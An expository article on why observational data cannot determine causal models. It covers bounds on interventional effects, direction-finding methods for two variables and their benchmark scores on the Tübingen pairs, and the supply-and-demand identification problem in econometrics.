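# Why observational data cannot determine the causal model that produced them

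## Models, interventions and what it means for data to settle a question

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug cures a disease or a tax lowers consumption, and more generally how changing one quantity would affect another. Much of the data it uses is observational, which means people collected it by watching a system without interfering with it. Experiments would often be more informative, but they tend to be too expensive or unethical to run on patients or whole economies. However well observational data are measured, infinitely many causal mechanisms could have produced any pattern they show, and these mechanisms imply different effects for the same action.

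Two quantities are enough to show the limit. Let X and Y each be either 0 or 1. Each comes out as 1 half of the time, and the two agree in 80% of cases. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, attach a story to these numbers. A person is sick on half of all days (X = 1). After a sick day the person goes to the doctor (Y = 1) with probability 0.8, and after a healthy day with probability 0.2. The probabilities of the four combinations are then:

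| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This table is a joint distribution because it gives a probability for every combination of values. It is also the observational distribution, because nobody interfered with the system. Conditional probabilities can be calculated from it by division. Among the cases with X = 1, the share with Y = 1 is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, written P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8. Suppose these four numbers are known exactly. The question is how Y would be distributed if someone set X to 1.

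### Three mechanisms behind one table

Answering it requires a structural causal model, which describes how the table is generated. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as consisting of measured variables, unmeasured background variables (the noise), a probability distribution for the noise, and one equation for each measured variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its noise. Running the model means drawing the noise, working through the equations in order and recording the result. Many runs give the observational distribution. The model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

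Here are three models that all yield the table.

- **X causes Y.** X is a fair coin. Y copies X, except that independent noise flips the copy 20% of the time.
- **Y causes X.** Y is the fair coin, and X is the copy with 20% flips.
- **A hidden common cause.** An unrecorded fair coin U comes first. X and Y each copy U, and each has its own independent 11.3% chance of a flip. They agree when both copy correctly or both flip, which happens with probability 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.8.

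In the common-cause model, X and Y are conditionally independent given U, so once U is known, learning X does not change the probability of Y. Data on U would therefore provide a clue to the mechanism. Without U there is no such clue, because, as *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) points out, any nontrivial conditional independence involves at least three variables. The three models are observationally equivalent, which means that they give the same observational distribution.

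An intervention distinguishes them. The notation do(X=1) means that someone sets X to 1 from outside the model. This replaces X's equation with the constant 1, leaves every other equation unchanged, and deletes the arrows into X from the graph. If X causes Y, then Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, then Y is a fair coin flip that doesn't depend on X, so the probability is 0.5. It is also 0.5 in the common-cause model, because Y still copies U.

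In the story about the doctor, most people would pick the right model at once because they know that the sickness comes before the visit and so cannot be caused by it. That knowledge does not come from the table, which is symmetrical in X and Y. Sood and Shah use the story to show how much observing a visit differs from causing one. Of the people found at the doctor's, 80% were sick, but if someone pays a person $100 to go, the chance that the person was sick stays at 50%.

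An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug in which 74% of the patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. But giving the drug to everybody would result in 25% survival, compared with 40% if nobody received it. In that model, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps only them. Doctors prescribe it mostly to these patients because the doctors respond to a symptom that only resistant patients show.

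A counterfactual is another kind of question, about what would have happened in one case, with the same noise, had something been different. In the model where X causes Y, consider a case with X = 1 and Y = 1. The noise did not flip the copy, so with X = 0 this case would have had Y = 0. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example that distinguishes the two kinds of question. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads rather than tails as a policy has no effect on expected winnings, but calling tails on that flip would have won you $10,000.

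### The range from 0.4 to 0.9

So far the candidates for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) are 0.8 and 0.5, but the table is consistent with an entire interval of values. A short derivation gives that interval.

Every case has a value that Y would take if X were 1, whether or not X is 1. Statisticians call this a potential outcome. For the half of the cases that have X = 1 anyway, it is the Y on record, so 80% of them have Y = 1. The other half have X = 0, and nobody has seen what they would do under X = 1. Let q be the probability that such a case would have shown Y = 1. Averaging over the two halves gives

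P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q = 0.4 + 0.5q.

Since q is a probability, the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If X causes Y with no hidden common cause, the X = 0 cases would have had the same distribution of Y as the X = 1 cases, so q = 0.8 and the answer is 0.8. If X does not affect Y, their Y values would have stayed the same, so q = 0.2 and the answer is 0.5.

One family of models shows that every value of q from 0 to 1 is possible. Let U be a hidden fair coin, let X copy U without error, and let Y depend on both. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X and U are both 1, with probability 0.2 when both are 0, and with probability q when X is 1 and U is 0. (The model also needs a probability r for X = 0 and U = 1.) While X copies U, the combination of X = 1 with U = 0 never occurs, so q has no effect on the observed data. The intervention do(X=1) sets X to 1 regardless of U, and q then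 applies in half of the cases. Each value of q therefore gives a different model with the same table, which means that infinitely many models can produce that table.

Bareinboim and colleagues apply an unreachable rule of this kind to an example in which treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. In one model, the treatment does nothing, and half of the patients recover whether or not they are treated. A second model produces the same data, but in it treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't prove that the treatment has no effect.

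The bounds are an instance of a general result, which Sjölander and Hössjer (2021), in *Novel bounds for causal effects based on sensitivity parameters*, credit to the economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins. For any value x of X,

P(X=x, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) ≤ P(X=x, Y=1) + 1 − P(X=x).

The method above splits the population by the value of X each case actually had, then sets the unknown probability to 0 and to 1 to get the bounds. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the resulting bounds on the effect of a two-valued treatment as sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the data alone. For a single value x, the width of the range is 1 − P(X=x), the share of cases that did not have that value, so the rarer a treatment is, the less we can learn from the data about what would happen if everyone received it. In worked examples from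 *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), the range is 0.158 to 0.730 for a treatment level found in 43% of cases and 0.023 to 0.882 for one found in 14%.

People usually want to know how much difference X makes, and the data pin that down even less precisely. By the same argument, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is 0.1 + 0.5r, which can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so the effect of moving X from 0 to 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Sjölander and Hössjer show that for two-valued variables the width of this interval is always exactly 1. Without data the difference could be anything from −1 to 1, so observation halves the range, but the range always includes zero. In records of 29,105 people in their late sixties, 12.4% of those who had smoked died within 44 months, against 9.8% of those who never had. The bounds on the effect of smoking on the risk of death run from −70.8 to +29.2 percentage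 points. Most of those values are implausible, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the four counts of who had smoked and who died.

The derivation of these bounds assumes that forcing X to the value it already has changes nothing, so people are not quite right to call them assumption-free. Wang and colleagues call this the consistency assumption and point out that it requires a well-defined treatment. "Making someone obese" is ill-defined because there are many ways to raise a person's weight, and they may not all affect the heart in the same way.

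### Two recipes that fit any data

The problem extends beyond the case of two variables with two values each, as two general constructions show. Each starts from an arbitrary joint distribution and builds a causal model that reproduces it.

The first recipe is the chain rule of probability. Any joint distribution is a product in which each variable appears conditional on those before it; for three variables,

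P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b).

The product becomes a model when each variable has an independent noise term, uniform between 0 and 1, and an equation that converts the noise into a value with the right conditional probabilities. A two-valued variable, for example, equals 1 when its noise term is below the probability of a 1 given the earlier variables. The graph has an arrow from each variable to all later ones. The variables can go in any order, since P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c) is the same distribution. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible orders, each with its own graph and a perfect fit. Intervening on c may change a in the order c, b, a, but cannot in the order a, b, c. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that a factorization is just a way to describe the joint distribution and does not retain the causal information in the graph.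 If there is a true graph, one factorization matches the real mechanisms, but the distribution doesn't show which one.

The other recipe uses a single hidden variable. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that any collection of two-valued variables with a joint distribution has a common cause that makes them all conditionally independent. Their proof builds it. Give the hidden variable one value for each possible combination of the measured ones, let each value occur as often as its combination does, and let every measured variable read its own entry off. For the 80% example the hidden variable has four values, "00", "01", "10" and "11", with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4; X is the first digit and Y the second. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, states the theorem for variables with more values as well. No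 measured variable affects any other in such a model, so an intervention on one of them leaves the rest exactly as they were. Whatever correlations a data set contains, then, there is a model that fits it perfectly and in which none of them is an effect of one measured variable on another. (Bareinboim and colleagues use this construction in proving that the limit holds for every causal model.)

Suppes and Zanotti themselves write that the artificial character of such a variable severely limits its scientific interest. That seems right, and a scientist who proposed one as an explanation would convince few people. But this objection rests on a judgement about which mechanisms are plausible, and that judgement does not come from the data. A general preference for simple models cannot replace it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious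 foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if they were, simplicity would not help with the 80% table, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" are equally simple there, yet one gives 0.8 where the other gives 0.5.

### Identifiability

What, then, would it take for data to settle a causal question? The standard answer has two ingredients, the data and a set of admissible models, which are the models that satisfy whatever assumptions the investigator is willing to make. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give the definition in this form. Write g(M) for the answer that model M gives to the question. The answer is identifiable if, for any two admissible models M₁ and M₂,

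same observational distribution ⟹ g(M₁) = g(M₂).

An answer is identifiable if all admissible models that fit the data give that answer. To show that an answer is not identifiable, it is enough to find two admissible models that fit the data equally well but give different answers. Most of the arguments about particular cases take this form.

Identifiability is thus relative to assumptions. For the 80% table and the question P(Y=1 | do(X=1)):

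| Assumption | Possible q | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond consistency | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Setting X to 1 never turns Y from 1 to 0 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| X has no effect on Y | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| X causes Y, with no hidden common cause | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The data are the same in every row. Where an interval remains, the answer is partially identified and lies within that interval. Manski has long argued that researchers should report such intervals when their credible assumptions yield nothing sharper. Under his "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. The last two rows illustrate this trade-off, since each row's assumption yields a single number and the two numbers contradict each other.

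A larger sample would not narrow the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. It would only reduce sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having seen only some of the cases. The standard error of the 80% agreement rate falls from 4 percentage points with a hundred cases to 0.04 with a million. But q remains unknown, because each further case with X = 0 adds an observation of Y under X = 0 and another missing observation of Y under X = 1. Manski traces the formal separation of this problem from sampling error to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed supposing that the whole probability distribution is known, which no finite sample achieves, and then asking what remains undetermined. A different kind of data would help. If someone assigns X by tossing a coin, the cases with X = 1 are on average like the rest, and the frequency of Y = 1 among them is the answer. Even an identifiable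 answer, though, may be out of reach for a researcher with a small sample.

The definition applies to one question at a time, and identifying an answer requires less than identifying a model. Someone with the complete structural causal model can compute any intervention or counterfactual from it. But suppose an investigator knows only that X does not affect Y. Then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5, whether Y causes X or a hidden common cause drives both. If the investigator instead knows that X causes Y and that there is no hidden common cause, the answer is 0.8. The graph is then known too, but Y's equation is not. Y might copy X except in 20% of cases, where noise flips the copy. Or Y might always copy X in 60% of cases, be 1 regardless of X in 20% and be 0 regardless in 20%. Both equations give Y = 1 with probability 0.8 under do(X=1) and 0.2 under do(X=0). They differ only in their counterfactuals,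 so someone deciding whether to set X to 1 for everybody does not need to choose between them.

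## Two correlated quantities: which one is the cause?

Weather stations at high altitude record lower temperatures than stations near sea level. Anyone who knows what the two variables are can tell that altitude affects temperature, because carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, while cooling the air doesn't change a station's altitude. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use this pair to pose the harder problem of inferring the causal direction from the data points alone, without labels.

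The 80% table gave no clue about direction because it was symmetrical in X and Y. The joint distribution of two continuous variables has more detail than a table of four probabilities, and under some assumptions we can tell from its shape which variable is the cause. We can't do this in the case that statistics courses teach first, a linear relationship with Gaussian variables.

### The bell-curve pair

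Let X have a standard normal distribution, which is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let E be independent noise with the same distribution, and let

Y = 0.6X + 0.8E.

The variance of Y is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so Y is also standard normal, and its correlation with X is 0.6. Suppose instead that Y is the cause and X = 0.6Y + 0.8E′, where E′ is standard normal noise independent of Y. Both variables are again standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models are observationally equivalent.

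If X really causes Y, then solving the reversed equation for its noise term gives E′ = 0.8X − 0.6E. The covariance of E′ with Y is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. E′ therefore has every property that the reversed model requires of its noise, although it is only a mixture of X and E. Mooij and colleagues show with a general formula that the same is true for any slope and any noise variance.

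Under do(X=2), the model in which X causes Y gives Y = 1.2 + 0.8E, with a mean of 1.2. In the model in which Y causes X, the mean of Y stays at 0. An experiment with 25 trials would be enough to distinguish the models, because the average of Y would have a standard error of at most 0.2, a sixth of the gap between the two predicted means.

With a hidden common cause, the true slope can be any real number. Let U be a hidden standard normal variable, let X copy U, and let

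Y = bX + (0.6 − b)U + 0.8E.

When X equals U, the terms with b cancel and Y = 0.6X + 0.8E, as before. The intervention do(X=2) breaks the link between X and U, and the mean of Y becomes 2b, which is −10 if b = −5. Unlike the probability in the 80% table, Y has no upper or lower limit, so its mean under the intervention could be any number.

Exact copying is not essential. Suppose U accounts for only a share s of the variance of X, and independent normal noise for the rest. The same calculation of variances shows that a true slope of b can produce the data whenever

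s ≥ (b − 0.6)² / ((b − 0.6)² + 0.64).

If X has no effect on Y, U must account for at least 36% of the variance of X. A slope of −1 requires at least 80%. An investigator who could rule out hidden causes above a certain strength could therefore bound the slope, but the correlation alone doesn't rule out any such causes.

### Noise without a bell curve

We ignore hidden causes for now. The reversal depended on the variables being jointly normal, because zero covariance then implies independence. For other distributions, it often does not.

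Let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + E. For any given X, the values of Y spread evenly over an interval of width 2 centred on X, so the error in predicting Y from X has the same distribution whatever X is. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the residual R = X − Y/2. When Y is 0, X can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and so can R. When Y is 1, X must lie between 0 and 1, so R lies between −0.5 and 0.5. R is uncorrelated with Y, but its spread depends on Y, so it can't be independent noise. Any other slope would leave a residual that correlates with Y, so no linear model with independent noise runs from Y to X.

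A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s makes this general. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the sums are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both with a nonzero weight must be normal. To apply it, let Y = φX + N with φ ≠ 0 and N independent of X, and try to reverse the model with some slope ψ. The residual is

X − ψY = (1 − φψ)X − ψN.

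If ψ is neither 0 nor 1/φ, X and N both appear in Y and in the residual, so the residual can be independent of Y only if X and N are both normal. If ψ is 0, the residual is X, and if ψ is 1/φ, it is a multiple of N. Y depends on both X and N, so the residual is not independent of Y in either case. A linear model with a nonzero slope is therefore reversible only when the cause and the noise are both normal. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) states the result this way.

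The Norwegian statistician Olav Reiersøl had already found a related result in 1950. He studied a straight-line relation between two quantities that researchers can only measure with normally distributed errors, and proved that the data determine the slope unless the true quantities are also normally distributed. In his problem and in this one, the useful information is only in features of the distribution beyond its means, variances and correlations, and standard regression ignores those features.

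In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues extended the result to any number of variables. Their model, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), assumes linear equations, independent non-normal noise terms, no causal loops and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions the observational distribution determines the whole causal graph. They proved this using independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from linear mixtures of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the connection in detail.

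However, the theorem applies when the distribution is known exactly. If the noise is nearly normal, both directions fit the data almost equally well, and telling them apart may take more data than anyone has.

### Curved relations and the exceptions that remain

Curvature, like non-normal noise, can reveal which variable is the cause. In 2009 Patrik Hoyer and colleagues studied the additive-noise model Y = f(X) + E, in which f may be any smooth curve and E is independent of X. Mooij and colleagues illustrate it with Y = tanh(X) + E, where X and E are both normal and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A change in X shifts the distribution of Y without altering its shape, but the distribution of X given Y changes shape as Y changes. A value of Y near 0 usually comes from the steep middle of the curve, which covers a narrow range of X, whereas a value above 1 may come from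 anywhere along the flat part.

Hoyer's team derived a differential equation that the function and the two distributions must satisfy for a reversed additive-noise model to exist. The equation has few solutions, which Zhang and Hyvärinen sorted into five classes in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (2012). They assumed that the densities and the function are smooth, that the noise can take any real value, and that neither the function nor the slope of the noise's log density has a flat stretch.

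| Cause | Noise | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Linear |
| Log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Linear |
| Exponential tail on at least one side | Log-mix-lin-exp | Always rising or always falling, level at one end |
| Generalized mixture of two exponentials | Log-mix-lin-exp | Always rising or always falling, level at one end |
| Exponential tails on both sides | Generalized mixture of two exponentials | Always rising or always falling, level at one end |

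A density is log-mix-lin-exp if its logarithm has the form c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, as the Gumbel distribution's does. A generalized mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to some power of c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v). The logistic distribution is an example.

A model must belong to one of these classes to be reversible, but membership is not always enough. In the second row, the exponential rate c₂ of the cause must also equal minus the slope times the corresponding rate of the noise, which is unlikely for an arbitrary mechanism. It follows from this classification that the direction is always identifiable within the model if the function takes the same value at two different points, as a U-shaped curve does. If the noise is normal, the direction is unidentifiable only when the function is linear and the cause is also normal.

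For a given function and noise, the cause distributions that allow a reversal lie in a three-dimensional subset of an infinite-dimensional space. This describes the space of distributions and doesn't show how often real data come close to an exception, though it is sometimes the basis for calling the exceptions rare. The case in the first row is a decent approximation to a great deal of data.

### Equal noise variances and the choice of units

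Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann showed that even linear models with normal noise are identifiable if every noise term has the same variance. Suppose X has variance s² and Y = bX + N, where b ≠ 0 and N also has variance s². Then Y has variance (b² + 1)s², which is always larger than s², so the cause is the variable with the smaller variance. The equal-variance assumption may not suit the data, however. In the bell-curve pair both variables have variance 1, so no equal-variance model fits in either direction.

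Variance also depends on units. Suppose the standard deviation across the weather stations is half a kilometre for altitude and 3 degrees for temperature. The equal-variance assumption then implies that altitude is the cause. If we measure altitude in metres instead, its standard deviation is 500, and the same assumption implies that temperature causes altitude.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) examined algorithms that had seemed very good at recovering causal graphs from simulated data. One of them, NOTEARS, looks for the graph with the smallest total squared prediction error. A variable with no cause in the graph contributes its full variance to that error, so for two correlated variables the error is smaller when the one with the smaller variance is the cause.

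The simulations happened to favor methods that treated lower-variance variables as causes of higher-variance ones. Their designers typically drew coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, and each variable accumulated variance from everything upstream of it. In the graphs that Reisach and colleagues simulated, on average more than 94% of causal paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A baseline that sorted the variables by variance and ran regressions in that order did as well as the leading algorithms. After the data were rescaled to give every variable the same variance, the leading algorithms failed to recover the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

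In theory, this criticism doesn't apply to methods that look at residuals, because whether a residual is independent of a predictor doesn't depend on units. DirectLiNGAM, Shimizu's later version of his algorithm, gives the same answer on any scale. The criticism still partly applies to benchmarks, because Reisach and colleagues also found that the simulations leave a pattern in the correlations that an algorithm could exploit even after rescaling.

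### With unrestricted functions, both directions fit

A more basic objection is that all of these results come from forbidding the rival model. In the uniform example, X given Y is uniform over an interval centred on Y/2 with half-width 1 − |Y|/2. So let Y come first, with the distribution it has in the data, and let

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)V,

where V is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y. This model reproduces the joint distribution of X and Y exactly. Under do(X=1) it leaves the mean of Y at 0, while the original model, Y = X + E, moves it to 1.

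For every continuous pair, the chain-rule construction supplies a rival model in which Y causes X and the noise is independent of Y. Darmois showed in 1952 how to calculate this noise term from the data. Its value for each case is the fraction of the cases with the same Y that have a smaller X. The existence of independent noise therefore never favours a direction, and any inference about direction depends on restrictions on how the noise enters the model.

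Location-scale models are somewhat less restrictive than additive-noise models. They have the form Y = f(X) + g(X)N, so the size of the noise can depend on the cause. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) cites proofs that these models still identify the direction except in pathological cases. The uniform example is one of those cases. Its reversed model is also a location-scale model, so an investigator who allows that class can no longer tell from the same data which variable is the cause.

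Mooij and colleagues accept that their principle is an empirical assumption. They argue that an effect-to-cause relation would look like additive noise only if the distribution and the mechanism happened to match in a special way, which they consider unlikely and connect with Occam's razor. The assumption can at least be refuted. If the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions, an additive-noise model without hidden causes is wrong. Researchers can also try the methods on pairs whose direction they already know.

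### Scores on real pairs

Mooij and colleagues collected 100 such pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. The collection, usually called the Tübingen pairs, now has 108, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real-world set. The original test regressed each variable on the other, measured how strongly the residuals depended on the predictor, and chose the direction with the weaker dependence. It was right for 63% of the pairs (± 10 points), while guessing would get 50%.

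More than a decade later, the scores are higher, but not dramatically. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports 54.1% and 66.3% for two versions of a statistical test on 98 pairs. The undecided pairs had an average correlation of 0.49, a sign of strongly linear relations according to the paper.

Three tests from 2026 compare a wider range of methods. Klippert and colleagues ran ten of them on the real pairs and on 18 simulated collections. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) tested a neural network they had trained only on simulated causal models. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) reran several older methods under the same rules, with no tuning and an answer required for every pair. The table gives some of their results on the real pairs, with less weight on pairs from the same source.

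| Method | Assumption or approach | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | Linear, non-normal noise | 49.8% | Blöbaum and colleagues |
| CAM | Nonlinear, additive noise | 57.8% | Klippert and colleagues |
| FoundCause | Training on simulated models | 68.4% | Blöbaum and colleagues |
| LOSCAR | Location-scale noise | 71.7% | Klippert and colleagues |
| SLOPE | Shorter description in the causal direction | 77.2% | Stienstra |
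| ROCHE | Location-scale, heavy-tailed noise | 77.3% | Klippert and colleagues |

DirectLiNGAM does no better than chance. Its theorem is correct, so it probably fails because many of these pairs are not linear. Letting the noise vary with the cause seems to help a good deal. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* (2026) supports this, reporting 71.1% for a method that allows varying noise and 56.7% for CAM on 99 pairs.

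The order of the top few methods means little. With about a hundred pairs, the uncertainty is large. Stienstra's own compression method scored 74.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.2% to 84.7%. Scores also depend on details of the procedure. FoundCause scored 68.4% in its developers' test and 61.0% in one by Klippert and colleagues, who used a slightly different set of pairs. SLOPE's published score was 82.4%, and Stienstra found that most of the difference arose because that figure left out pairs for which the method gave no answer.

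The methods do much better on simulated data. On one simulated collection with additive noise, eight of the ten methods that Klippert and colleagues tested got all 100 pairs right. On the real pairs, the accuracy of the same ten methods ranged from 46.0% to 77.3%. Real pairs seem to contain some information about direction, since several methods clearly beat chance. But even the best methods are wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often for them to replace an experiment.

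### When neither variable is the cause

The Tübingen pairs are also easier than most research problems in one respect, because in each pair one variable is known to cause the other. Outside a benchmark, the two variables may instead have a common cause. The theorems above assume they do not, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that methods for two variables still commonly make this assumption.

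The residual test can favor the wrong model when a hidden variable causes both quantities. Suppose we change the uniform example so that U is hidden and uniform between −1 and 1, X copies U, and Y = U + E. The data are the same as before, so a linear model from X to Y still passes the test and the reversed model still fails it. But X has no effect on Y, and more data would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

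A hidden cause is easier to notice when X also has noise of its own. Let X = U + N₁ and Y = U + N₂, where U, N₁ and N₂ are independent and non-normal. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the residuals then depend on the predictor in both directions. An investigator who always picks the direction with the weaker dependence will still name a cause, so it is sensible to allow "neither" as an answer. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) applies this approach to 99 of the Tübingen pairs, sorting them into those that fit a linear model without a hidden cause, those that fit only with one, and those that probably need a nonlinear model. However, a good fit to a linear model with a hidden cause does not rule out a curved direct effect instead.

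Attempts to detect hidden common causes have had mixed results. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs with a direct effect and 500 with only a hidden common cause. The compression method found the right direction for 88.6% of the direct pairs, and its scores were typically about six times larger for the direct pairs than for the others, so a low score was a useful sign of a hidden common cause. SLOPE's confidence measure gave no such sign on the same data. FoundCause has a separate output for hidden common causes, which Blöbaum and colleagues graded with the F₁ score. This score is 1 if a method flags all of the affected pairs and no others. FoundCause scored 0.30 on simulations like those it was trained on, and 0.09 on benchmark data from which they had removed 15% of the variables.

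If a hidden common cause acts in addition to a direct effect, the data may still reveal the direction of that effect. LOSCAR was right for 82% of simulated pairs with such a hidden cause and 79% of similar pairs without one. But someone planning an intervention needs to know more than the direction. In the bell-curve pair, an investigator who was certain that Y does not affect X, but could not exclude a hidden common cause, would still not know whether raising X raises Y, lowers it or has no effect on it.

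## Market prices and quantities: the search for a demand curve

In each of the pairs above, one quantity affected the other or a hidden variable affected both. Buyers and sellers together determine both the price of a good and the quantity sold, so this pair fits neither description. Economists encountered this problem when they tried to estimate demand curves in the early twentieth century, and they developed much of the theory of identifiability while trying to solve it.

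A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price. It normally slopes down, since people buy less of something when it costs more. In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore reported that the price and output of pig iron rose and fell together from year to year. He concluded that the demand curve slopes up for goods like pig iron, which other producers use as inputs.

Philip Wright, then teaching at Harvard, had a simpler explanation. Business conditions move the demand for iron up and down, while the supply curve (the quantity sellers would offer at each price) stays roughly where it is. The yearly points then lie along the supply curve, which slopes up. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) recounts the dispute. Moore thought his statistical laws were better for prediction than textbook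 curves because they described changes that were really happening in society. Wright asked what would happen if ironmakers trusted the statistical law and quadrupled their output in the hope of proportionately higher prices. Moore's regularity might forecast iron prices quite well as long as nobody acted on it, but the ironmakers' plan is an intervention, so the regularity need not hold once they carry it out.

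### A cloud of points with no slope

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let p be the price and q the quantity, each as a deviation from its average, and let

demand: q = −p + u
supply: q = p + v.

The shocks u and v stand for everything apart from price that moves buyers and sellers, such as incomes or the cost of fuel. Suppose they are independent and both have variance 1. The market price is the one at which the two equations give the same quantity, so

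p = (u − v)/2 and q = (u + v)/2.

The covariance of p and q is (var u − var v)/4, which is 0. A regression of quantity on price therefore gives a flat line, although the two curves have slopes of −1 and +1. Someone who mistook this line for a demand curve would conclude that buyers don't respond to price.

With unequal variances, the slope of the regression is (var u − var v)/(var u + var v). If supply shocks have nine times the variance of demand shocks, the slope is −0.8, close to the demand curve's. If demand shocks have nine times the variance of supply shocks, it is +0.8, close to the supply curve's. Working (1927) argued in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* that the relative variability of demand and supply determines which of the two a fitted curve approximates. This would explain why Moore's curves for crops sloped down as expected, since the weather shifts the supply of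 crops a lot. But nobody can calculate the variances of u and v from prices and quantities without already knowing the slopes of the demand and supply curves.

### Any pair of slopes fits

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and publishes mixtures of them instead. In the example, two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives

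q = −p/3 + (2u + v)/3,

which the prankster presents as the demand curve. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives q = p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5, which passes for the supply curve. Every observation satisfies both equations because it satisfies the true ones, and the curves slope the way economists expect.

More generally, for any two different slopes a and b, we can define new shocks u′ = q − ap and v′ = q − bp. The equations q = ap + u′ and q = bp + v′ then reproduce every price and quantity exactly. The new shocks are usually correlated, since their covariance is (1 + ab)/2, but that is hardly a reason to reject the equations. General prosperity, for instance, could raise both the demand for a good and the wages of the people who make it.

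Even if the researcher assumes uncorrelated shocks, every pair of slopes with a product of −1 still fits, for example −0.5 and 2. If the shocks are normal, these models all give exactly the same distribution of prices and quantities. With non-normal shocks, independence would identify both slopes, for the same reason that it identified the direction of a linear relation earlier. To get back to −1 and 1, the researcher must also assume that the two shocks have equal variances and that demand slopes down.

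The rival models predict different effects for the same policy. Suppose the government charges sellers a tax of 1 per unit, so that they receive p − 1 when buyers pay p. The supply equation becomes q = b(p − 1) + v′, and the demand equation stays the same. The price buyers pay then rises by b/(b − a), and the quantity changes by ab/(b − a).

| Demand slope | Supply slope | Correlation of shocks | Change in price | Change in quantity |
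|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| −1/3 | 1/5 | 0.87 | +0.38 | −0.13 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.80 | +0.50 | −1.50 |

In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published an influential article on the statistics of simultaneous equations and exchanged letters about it with Jakob Marschak, the research director of the Cowles Commission in Chicago. *The "meteorological" and the "engineering" type of econometric inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) presents the correspondence. All four models in the table make the same forecasts, so any of them would do for "meteorological" inference, which only needs the regularities to continue. The differences between the models matter for "engineering" inference, where the aim is to change something. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) credits Haavelmo with being the first to recognize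 that economic models could guide policy.

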